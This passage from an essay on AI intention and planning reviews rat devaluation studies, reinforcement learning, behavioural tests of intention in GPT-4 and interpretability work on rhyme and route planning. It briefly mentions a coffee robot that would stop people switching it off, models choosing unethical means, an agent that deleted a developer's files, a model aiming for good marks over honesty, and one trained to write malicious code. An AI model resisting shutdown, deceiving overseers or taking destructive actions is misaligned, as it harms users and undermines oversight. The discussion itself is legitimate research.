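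Balleine and colleagues conclude that the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned by tasting the sugar water. So a rat that keeps performing it may be aiming at sugar water that, as far as it knows, is still good. They attribute the drop in the later action to a Pavlovian process, in which cues close to the reward arouse or dampen responding, and which needn't involve any expectation about what the action will achieve. An experimenter therefore has to check what the animal knows about the reward, and what else could have suppressed the response, before treating the result as evidence about aims.

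### Stored values and forward search

Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* explains the difference between practised and less practised rats with two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores, for each action in each situation, an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow. After acting, it compares the estimate with what happened and corrects it. If the estimate is 0.8, the reward is 1 and the learner corrects half of the error each time, the new estimate is 0.9. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is. When it has to choose, it works out the value of an action by predicting the consequences step by step, which is called forward search.

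In the lever task, pressing the lever puts a pellet in a tray, and going to the tray gets the pellet, which is worth 1 to a hungry rat. Both methods give pressing a value of 1. Suppose the rat then stops wanting the pellets, so they are worth 0. Forward search follows the same steps to a worthless pellet and gives pressing a value of 0. The stored value stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever again and finds the pellet worthless. The learner cannot correct it by subtracting the pellet's lost value, because the stored number contains no record of which reward it came from.

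The charging robot is a model-free learner in this sense, although it stores a tendency to turn rather than an estimate of reward. If charging began to damage its battery, the robot would still turn to a lit lamp as often as before. To correct this, someone would have to change the training program's rule and then let the robot turn to the lamp enough times for the weight to fall.

Forward search adapts faster, but it takes time and its errors grow with the number of steps. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both methods and uses whichever gives the more certain estimate for the action at hand. In their simulations, forward search was more reliable early on because it made better use of limited experience, but after long training stored values controlled the lever press. The two methods can also work together. Drummond and Niv report that expert chess players rarely look many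 moves ahead in the middle of a game and rely on a sense of which positions tend to turn out well, but near the end they search all the relevant lines.

Researchers can also run the devaluation test on artificial agents. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes a simulated agent that learned to leave by a left-hand exit and then received the goal of leaving by the right-hand one. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of practice changed their behaviour significantly in the first trials. The more practice the agents had, the more habitual their behaviour was after the switch, which matches the results from rats.

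The test is harder to interpret for a language model. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so it can't correct stored values by trial and error as a practising rat does. But it can respond immediately to new information in its text. If a developer tells a programming agent that nobody needs the test copy any more, the agent will probably stop rebuilding it. That could be forward search or a learned response to the news, since the training text contains many examples of people dropping a job when told it is unnecessary. Drummond and Niv point out that habits can be finely tuned to context. The rats in the 1981 experiments had no such practice at pressing less after coming to dislike a food.

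In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard a goal's ability to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch, even if they have never connected the two before. A language model therefore gives better evidence of an aim when it adjusts sensibly to an arrangement invented for the test, with no close parallel in its training, than when it drops an ordinary chore because someone tells it to.

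### Which learners act for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in several forms. He argues that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those that use a model of the environment for forward search are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons.

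This view is attractive partly because it shows how a belief could contribute to each movement, which critics complained that Dretske hadn't explained. In forward search, the system uses its prediction that pressing the lever will deliver food each time it chooses whether to press. If the prediction or the value of food changed, the choice would change too. The prediction functions like a belief and the value like a desire, so together they resemble what Davidson called a primary reason. The prediction isn't tied to one movement either, since it would lead the system to avoid the lever if the system came to dislike the food.

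*Agency as a functional kind (2026)* sets a stricter requirement, that an agent must essentially be able to model what would result from different actions. Anything without this ability wouldn't be even the minimal kind of agent that Butlin allows. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality (2025)* takes the opposite view. It compares learners that have no model of the world to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking, and credits them with a corresponding kind of intentionality.

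People perform many habitual actions intentionally. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose without working out what would happen otherwise, and a theory of intention that denied this would exclude much of what people do. But the driver's habits serve a journey they have in mind. If they turn towards their old address out of habit, they can notice the mistake and turn round. A purely model-free system has only stored values, with no representation of a goal against which to correct them. The comparison with human habits would be more convincing if the system could also notice when a habit had stopped serving its purpose.

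Forward search lets a system choose an action for the sake of an outcome, but that doesn't cover everything philosophers mean by intention. A system could search again at every step and change course whenever it found a slightly better option, without ever settling on anything in Bratman's sense.

### Intention as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, one of the three uses of "intention" that Anscombe distinguished. On this definition, an agent intended an outcome if securing that outcome by other means would remove the agent's reason for the action. The definition doesn't require the agent to choose its actions by any particular method. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would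 leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

In slightly simplified symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ another policy it could have followed. Let EU be expected utility, the average worth of the results weighted by their probabilities, and let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if there is some π′ for which

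EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set than Y satisfies the inequality. In other words, if the agent could have these outcomes without following π, some other policy would be at least as good. The ban on smaller sets keeps out side effects, which someone could otherwise add to Y without affecting the inequality.

Ward and colleagues tested the definition on a conversation with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, about a suspected heart attack. Their case is easier to follow with some invented numbers and a system that can call an ambulance itself. Suppose help is worth 10, making the call is worth −1, and the siren's noise is worth −1.

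| What is fixed in advance | Value of calling | Value of not calling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 | 0 | Call |
| Help is already coming | 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Don't call |
| Only the noise will occur anyway | 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 | −1 | Call |

With nothing fixed, the system calls. If help is already coming, the siren will sound whatever the system does, and not calling avoids the cost of the call. Putting help in Y therefore gives 8 ≤ 9, which is true, so the system intended to bring help. Putting only the noise in Y gives 8 ≤ −1, which is false. Putting both in Y gives 8 ≤ 9 again, but help alone was enough, so the noise doesn't belong in the set and was a side effect.

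An agent can also have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough by itself. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were certain to get one benefit without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If she were certain to get two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she wouldn't. Any two of the benefits therefore form a smallest set whose guarantee would change her decision. Each benefit belongs to such a set, so she intended all three. She also joins the charity's mailing list, but this never affects the sum, so she didn't intend it.

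The means to an end also count as intended. A robot that aims to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and to stop people from switching it off if that is necessary to get the coffee. The man who keeps pumping poisoned water because it is his job doesn't intend to poison the household on this definition, because he would pump even if someone else had already poisoned them. Ward and colleagues can still accept that he poisons them intentionally, because they are defining only the aim with which someone acts, not everything a person does intentionally.

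Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offered an earlier definition in 2018. As Ward and colleagues present it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable in question, the outcome is possible given what the agent does, and no possible outcome would be better for the agent. This gives the same answer as the newer definition for the ambulance, but the two can give different answers when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a video app chooses programmes to maximise viewing time, and a viewer sometimes falls asleep with it running. Sleep produces the most viewing, but the app can't cause it. On the 2018 definition, the app intends the viewer to watch only when the viewer falls asleep. On the newer definition, it intends the viewer to watch only when its choice of programme makes the difference, which is surely the better answer.

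### Testing language models

Nobody knows the utilities inside a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that this gives the same answers as the original definition if the system always chooses the best policy however its environment changes, and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. The second condition matters when options tie. If calling the ambulance had no downside, calling and not calling would both be worth 9 once help was on its way. A system that broke the tie by calling anyway would look as if it hadn't intended to bring help.

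In the original heart attack conversation, the user asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. They counted this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned one. When the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting, so naming just any fruit was not enough to make it stop.

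In one of Ward and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it, which is an awkward result. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. The added sentence both established that the user already had the knowledge and introduced an alarming word. Adams and Dickinson dealt with a similar problem by giving their control rats an aversion to a different food. The equivalent here would be to name C-4 while saying that the user doesn't know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the word would explain the refusal better than the user's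 knowledge does.

A larger study, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), turned the test into sets of multiple-choice questions. One question is what a user with a headache should do, and a second version adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores a point if it chooses a helpful answer to the first version and a different helpful answer to the second. Larger models and models further trained as chatbots generally scored higher. GPT-4 and the largest models from several other developers came close to a perfect score.

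The same study tested whether models would intentionally use unethical means. In one scenario, the only suitable job for the user was their boss's, and the options included spreading rumours about the boss. In a second version, the job no longer had to be the boss's. A model counted as intending the unethical step if it took the step only when the goal required it, which a model answering at random would do a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 scored highest and a chat version of Llama, Meta's language model, lowest. That version of Llama scored low because it typically chose the unethical option whether or not the goal required it, not because it behaved well.

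Changes of answer were easy to count because the questions were multiple-choice, but they were hard to interpret. A model might recommend something other than a painkiller because it is aiming at relief, or because people seldom recommend what someone has just done. The ambulance conversation is ambiguous in the same way. The results show that the answers depend on outcomes roughly as they would if the model had an intention, but not what inside the model produces that dependence.

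*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI (2026)* treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This definition may be useful for classifying research on deception, but it describes the designers' purpose, which can differ from what the network learns to do.

### Several aims, one training record

CoinRun is a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It didn't change course even when the coin was directly in front of it, so by the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places went to the coin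 wherever it was, so they passed the test.

On every training level, reaching the coin, reaching the end and simply running right had all produced the same behaviour and earned the same reward. Moving the coin shows that the coin alone wasn't the agent's reason for running, but it doesn't show whether the agent was aiming at the end of the level or had acquired a habit of running right. To find out, a tester would need levels where the end lay in another direction. Ward and colleagues also note that the full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which they couldn't do.

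*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* illustrates the same problem with mazes in which a simulated mouse looks for cheese. In two of its three tasks, every training method did well on levels where the intended goal and a substitute, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually sat, required the same behaviour. Only levels where the two goals required different behaviour could show which one an agent had learned to pursue. In the third task, which involved keys and chests, a mouse never needed more than three keys on these distinguishing levels, so one that carried more was probably giving too much weight to collecting keys.

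Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked which aim an agent will pursue when its training is consistent with more than one. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second target. An agent that has learned to reach a red cross might go for red things, for crosses, or only for red crosses. To find out which, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first in 100 attempts at each pair.

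The agents turned out to have fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen over B and an 88 per cent chance of being chosen over C. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training often survived the second. Two agents with the same final training could therefore prefer different objects because their earlier training differed.

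This result makes the distinction between habits and aims somewhat less clear. Brown and Young trained their agents with a model-free method, yet the agents chose consistently between objects in mazes they hadn't seen before. A habit of making particular movements couldn't explain that, but a general tendency to approach cross-shaped things could, even if the agents didn't predict what would happen when they arrived. Making the crosses undesirable and checking whether the agents still approached them, without further training, would help to distinguish this tendency from an aim.

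Knowing an agent's training history also helps an observer predict what it will do in new situations, as Brown and Young showed with a simple model of how preferences develop. Behaviour alone is less informative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* assumes that an AI system acts on a model of causes and effects, and derives bounds on what an observer can infer from its behaviour about its choices in new situations. The observer may be able to rule out some choices without being able to predict which of the others the system will make.

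Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a stronger result about honesty. They consider a system trained to answer questions about the weather, including things its developers can't observe. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. As long as the developers' marks are right, the two policies produce the same answers. Suppose that after training a wind gauge jams at zero, and the system can tell from other readings that it is windy. An honest system reports wind, while one that aims at good marks reports no wind if it expects the developers to trust the gauge. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The proof doesn't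 cover methods that also examine the network's internal states.

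## Inner states of language models that resemble intentions

Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over those who study rats because they can record every activation a network computes, change some partway through a calculation, and see how that affects the rest. If a network intends anything, the intention is presumably a pattern of activations, so researchers can look for a pattern that functions as an intention would.

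In "Intention-like representations in language models?", Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, assesses two candidates for such representations by comparing each with five features that philosophers have associated with intentions. The abstract is on PhilPeople (*Iwan Williams*), and Williams explains the argument in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*).

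### Five marks of an intention

Williams starts with directive function, which is to change the world to match the state. The shopper's list of things to buy has this function, but the detective's list of what the shopper bought doesn't. Intentions also vary in how far ahead they reach, which Williams calls distality. A person can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in their sixties. Intentions vary in abstraction too, since a dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left open which job, when, and how to get it.

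Williams takes the last two marks, commitment and a role in planning, largely from Bratman. An intention involves commitment when it settles a choice between conflicting desires and resists reconsideration. It plays a role in planning when it prompts a search for ways to carry it out and rules out plans that conflict with it. The two marks support each other, since abstract intentions need planning to fill in the details, and planning needs a settled choice to start from.

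Williams suspects that "Do language models have intentions?" has no clean yes or no answer, because a state could have some of the five marks and lack others. He doesn't offer the marks as a definition.

### Function vectors

A language model given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will usually continue with "down". The prompt doesn't mention opposites, and the model's weights haven't changed, so something in its activations must carry the task from the examples to the answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system, to trace the task to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Together these heads carry a compact pattern that they call a function vector.

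In the key test, Todd and colleagues inserted function vectors into a model while it was processing text that contained no examples of the task, and the model performed the task anyway. In Williams's illustration, a model given only the word "common" produces "rare" when researchers insert the vector for opposites. Translating from English to Spanish and naming a country's capital each have their own vector.

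A vector might do this just by making certain words more likely, such as Spanish ones. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors often contain information about which outputs are possible, but this information alone wasn't enough to reconstruct a working vector. They could also, to some extent, add vectors together to make a model perform a new, more complex task.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, in terms of features. These are components that a second network learns to pick out, and they often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "antonym" were active just before the model gave the opposite of "small". When the researchers suppressed these features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a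 synonym instead, in English, French and Chinese.

This swap worked only when the inserted features were about four times as strong as in the synonym prompt, so it is better evidence of what the features can make the model do than of how much they contribute at their ordinary strength.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Williams's other candidate comes from the same study by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end.

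The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted one for "green". This changed the final word, but only when they did it at the line break. They also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which had activated features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, suited to ending in "habit". So the state at the line break influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it.

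When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began with boxes of books and originally continued with them stacked to the ceiling. After the researchers inserted "green", it continued with shelves "vibrant and green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with the first line, so the need to rhyme can't explain why the model wrote towards it.

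This generalises only to a limited extent. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the rest or had planned them in a way their tools didn't detect. They report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they describe are successes.

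### How the two candidates compare

Williams's assessment comes out roughly as follows.

| Mark | Function vector | Planned rhyme word |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Makes the model perform a task, even in a new prompt | Makes the line end in the planned word |
| Time horizon | Some range, though an opposite follows at once | About a line of verse |
| Abstraction | Specifies the task but not the answer | Specifies a word, while a feature for a rhyming sound is more abstract |
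| Commitment | Weak | Weak, since "rabbit" and "habit" are active together |
| Role in planning | The experiments didn't look for one | Shapes the words leading up to the rhyme |

The entries for directive function need some qualification. If a state gets its function from its history, it may cause an output without having the function of causing it, depending on how the model was trained. Williams also points out that a model processes a user's whole prompt before it produces a word, so a state that is active early in the prompt isn't producing any output at that moment. Williams suggests that the same state could have a descriptive function while the model reads the prompt, representing that the examples are pairs of opposites, and only later direct the model to give an opposite.

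But timing alone can't settle whether a state is directive. A shopper writes a list before entering the shop, and the list is directive because of how the shopper will use it. Likewise, a model computes a state at one position and can draw on it at later positions through its attention heads. The state is directive if those later steps use it to choose words. Lindsey and colleagues tested this for the rhyme, and changing the state at the line break changed the line. A state from the middle of a long prompt would need a similar test before being called directive.

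Of the marks of intention, the rhyme study gives the strongest evidence for planning. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for "rabbit" and "habit", which Williams compares to the way a goal prompts someone to think of ways to achieve it. Each candidate word then constrains the rest of the line.

Both candidates fit the commitment requirement poorly. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, and both influence which words come next. A person drawn to holidays in both Denmark and Thailand is in a similar state before deciding, and we would say that they want both but don't yet intend either. Williams describes the features as biasing the model towards an outcome without settling on it. He thinks the problem may be fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once and a bias is usually enough for producing text, though he allows that researchers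 may yet find a further state that does settle the outcome. The random draw that picks each word is also part of his argument. The other half of commitment is resistance to reconsideration, which the rhyme experiments didn't test.

Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects, some of them surprising, but differ from human intentions in important ways. He told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that we may have to accept them as an edge case. How much the missing commitment matters depends on the theory of intention. On Bratman's theory, a state without commitment is at best an unusually well-organised desire. Davidson's early account doesn't require commitment, so the "rabbit" feature is a fair candidate for the want. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the whole approach, arguing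 that methods that match inner states to everyday mental categories are too fragile.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers usually look for a plan inside a model by training a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the model's activations. In 2025, Dong and colleagues prompted language models to write stories and trained probes to predict properties of the responses from the models' activations on the prompt. The probes succeeded, and Dong and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had planned their responses.

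Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model hasn't necessarily planned a word just because a probe can predict it from the model's internal state. If a model only counts in twos, a probe could easily predict the number it will output five steps later, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The state must cause the model to produce the planned word later, which they call forward planning, and to produce earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

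Their example is a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It might have a state for "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that state might stop it from saying "Austin", which would meet the first condition. But anyone can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital, so the state for "Austin" probably plays no part in producing "is". In that case, the model hasn't worked backwards from its goal.

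An experiment on rhyming couplets shows that decoding a word from a model's activations can be poor evidence that those activations cause the model to write it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of openly available models, with up to 70 billion weights, to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyming word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On this evidence alone, the largest model in each family seems to have a plan at the line break.

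Ma and Rui then took a first line with one rhyme, replaced the activations at its line break with those from a line with a different rhyme, and let the model continue. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, this produced the other line's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, which come from Alibaba and Meta, it had almost no effect. Although the line break in those models held information about the rhyme, they used the activations at the last word of the first line, and changing those did change the rhyme.

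In Gemma, Ma and Rui also traced how the information reached the line break. They changed the model's internal representation of the last word and passed on only what five attention heads carried from it to the line break. This produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. A developer using the probes to monitor a model's plans would have got much the same reading from a state that controls the rhyme as from one that has no effect on it.

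### How common planning is

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To switch a model's rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged its activations over many lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the averages. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at a single position near the end of the first line. The model then wrote the second line without further interference.

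Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average is (2, 5) for lines that rhyme with "sick" and (4, 1) for lines that rhyme with "pain". The difference is (2, −4), and multiplying it by 1.5 gives (3, −6). Adding this to an activation of (2, 5) gives (5, −1), which is slightly beyond the average for "pain". Maar and colleagues found that overshooting made the effect more consistent, because they could only estimate the averages roughly.

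The change worked in every model when made at the last word of the first line. Except for those that were worst at rhyming, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without the change. This doesn't yet show planning, because altering a model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with would also change the rhyme if the model improvised its line and only looked back for the rhyme at the end.

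A better test is whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. One model continued a line about reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the change towards "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain" instead. Maar and colleagues took second lines like these, removed the last word, and asked the models to complete them without the first line. The models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for lines written under the change as for ordinary ones. The words in the middle of the line therefore led towards the new rhyme, which is evidence of backward planning.

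Maar and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale in answers to questions. When they changed the activations at the question mark so that a model would answer "heart" instead of "eye", it also became more likely to write "a" instead of "an", even though the article comes before the noun. All 23 models showed this effect. They conclude that planning is a general mechanism, present even in models with a billion weights.

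Hanna and Ameisen found only limited planning in the Qwen models they studied, which had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this reliably, and the two smallest always produced "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the models less likely to produce "an". Amplifying them to five times their normal strength corrected many of the mistakes, while amplifying random features didn't help. Much of the effect disappeared when the researchers stopped these features from influencing others, so the features worked largely through intermediate steps. This meets their two conditions for planning, but the plan reaches only one word ahead.

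When writing couplets, the same models showed little sign of working backwards from the rhyme. The largest found a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and inserting features for a different sound produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the lines written after this change led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen traced a simpler method in the larger models. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" direct attention back to the end of the first, where the model finds the sound to rhyme with. Occasionally a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active slightly earlier, soon enough to help produce the words leading up to it, as in "in the night".

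The studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept inserting the new rhyme while they compared the two lines, which may have produced the rhyme regardless of the words in the line. Maar and colleagues stopped influencing the model and removed the first line, so any preparation for the rhyme had to be in the second line itself. Their test is more sensitive, but an above-chance result is compatible with a good deal of improvisation. Together, the results are better evidence that small models make short plans than that they plan a whole line.

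Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why such models might plan so little. During next-word training, the text always supplies the correct next word, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" never has to find a noun to follow it. A model that learns from the results of its own outputs has to continue from its own earlier words, so reinforcement learning may put more pressure on it to plan. This fits Butlin's view that training must be sensitive to an output's consequences to produce an agent. Newer agents have had more reinforcement learning, so they may plan more than the models in these experiments.

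### An agent's map and route

Planning a route is closer than planning a rhyme to what people ordinarily mean by acting on an intention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes towards a goal square. The model saw each maze as text and chose one step at a time. It was run ten times on each of 300 mazes, which were 7 to 15 squares across. It chose the best moves less often as the mazes became larger and more cluttered. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference.

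Some mazes contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this comes from an association learned in training, since collecting keys is usually useful in games. The model resembles the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, except that it can explain what the key is for.

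The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations before and after it wrote out its reasoning. The probes could decode a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and a plan for several moves. The activations contained more information about the overall layout and the longer route before the reasoning, and more about the next move after it. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded map.

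A decoded map can help explain failures. A model that walks into a dead end may not be aiming for the goal, or it may be aiming for it but be mistaken about where the walls are, and behaviour alone doesn't show which. Similarly, decoding where Claude Code took the 614 folders to be could have helped explain why it deleted the developer's files.

The evidence that the decoded plan is really a plan is weaker. The layout of a maze largely determines the best route, so a flexible enough probe could compute the moves from the map even if the model hadn't. Decoding a plan also doesn't show that the model's steps depend on it. To test that, researchers would have to change the planned route inside the model, leave the maze as it is, and see whether the model took the new route. In a similar experiment, researchers found that a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had a representation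 of the board, and that changing this representation changed its predictions.

### Words a model is ready to say

In 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to find internal states that are ready to affect what a model says. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in an internal state would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. For a given state, the method gives a ranked list of words that such a state tends to make the model say.

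These lists contain more than predictions of the next word. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Once a model had been trained as a chatbot, its reactions to a request, such as concern about safety, appeared while it was still processing the user's message.

That seems to answer Williams's doubt about states that are active during reading, because the method selects states for their effect on later output. But it selects them for their average effect across many texts, which may differ from their effect in the text being read. The method also doesn't separate beliefs from intentions. While the model was reading faulty code, the lists showed that it had detected a bug. A state that registers a bug will tend to make the model mention bugs, just as a programmer's belief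 that there is a bug would, even without a plan to mention them.

The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the inner states of a model trained to write malicious code, and the researchers describe them as signs of the model's intentions. The words might reflect a plan to deceive, or only the model's recognition of what kind of code it was writing. Suppressing them and checking whether the model stopped writing malicious code would help to decide between these interpretations.

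The researchers did intervene in this way in another experiment. They trained a model to explain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lists. Suppressing the corresponding states removed most of the improvement. So states that prepare a model to say something can also influence what it does, though in this case they work more like considerations that bear on many choices than like an intention to do one particular thing.

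### Intentions and artificial artists

Williams and five other philosophers apply evidence about models' inner states to art in "Artificial Artists and their Intentions". Many philosophers argue that current AI models can't author artworks because making art requires intentions and the models have none. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the paper distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship, and argues that all three may arise in at least some generative models. It concludes that if something still prevents a model from being an artist, it is unlikely to be a lack of intentions.

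The claim is only that such intentions may arise. The rhyme study partly supports it, because researchers found a state in the model that shaped a line of verse before the model wrote it. But a poet usually intends more than to end a line with a certain word, and an intention to write a poem would also have to guide the choice of rhymes. Researchers have changed a model's planned rhyme and got a different line. They would need a comparable experiment on the larger aim before they could conclude that a model intends to write the poem.

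## Commitment, self-knowledge and whose intention it would be

Williams found that language models have states that resemble intentions in several ways but show little commitment. Some critics think no network could have commitment at all. Others hold that to have intentions, an agent must know what it is doing without observing itself, or must be able to think of itself as "I". These critics all deny that some particular thing has intentions, but it isn't obvious what that thing would be in a language model, because the same weights may be used in thousands of conversations at once.

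### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues from commitment to a conclusion about moral responsibility. The argument runs as follows.

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
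4. Language models have no such states and can't take their actions as their own.
5. So language models can't be morally responsible.

Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses a commitment, which the deceiver could defend or disown. The second and fourth steps matter most for intention, because on Bratman's theory a state that settles nothing for the agent would hardly be an intention.

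Keshet's case for the fourth step rests partly on sampling. Because each word is a random draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and Keshet says this variation is randomness, not choice. On this view, a model that writes several solutions and selects the most common one still hasn't endorsed it.

A random draw isn't a choice, but a choice could still happen elsewhere in the system. Keshet also holds that free will doesn't depend on whether an action is random. If a developer removed the randomness by making the software always take the most probable word, Keshet would not regard the model as any more committed. The fourth step therefore rests on the claim that the model's states mean nothing to it, which is part of the dispute over derived purposes.

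Part of the supporting evidence also doesn't fit current models. Keshet writes that developers use sampling only after training, and that training teaches a model statistical regularities in text. This describes next-word training but not reinforcement learning, which trains the network on answers sampled from its own predictions.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, would say that a model is committed if something in it plays the role of a commitment. Keshet replies that a system can match the inputs and outputs of a committed agent without owning its actions. But functionalists also care about the roles of states inside the system, so this reply doesn't resolve whether a model can be committed. To find out, someone would have to look inside the model for a state that settles a choice and makes the model resist reconsidering it.

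### When a choice settles

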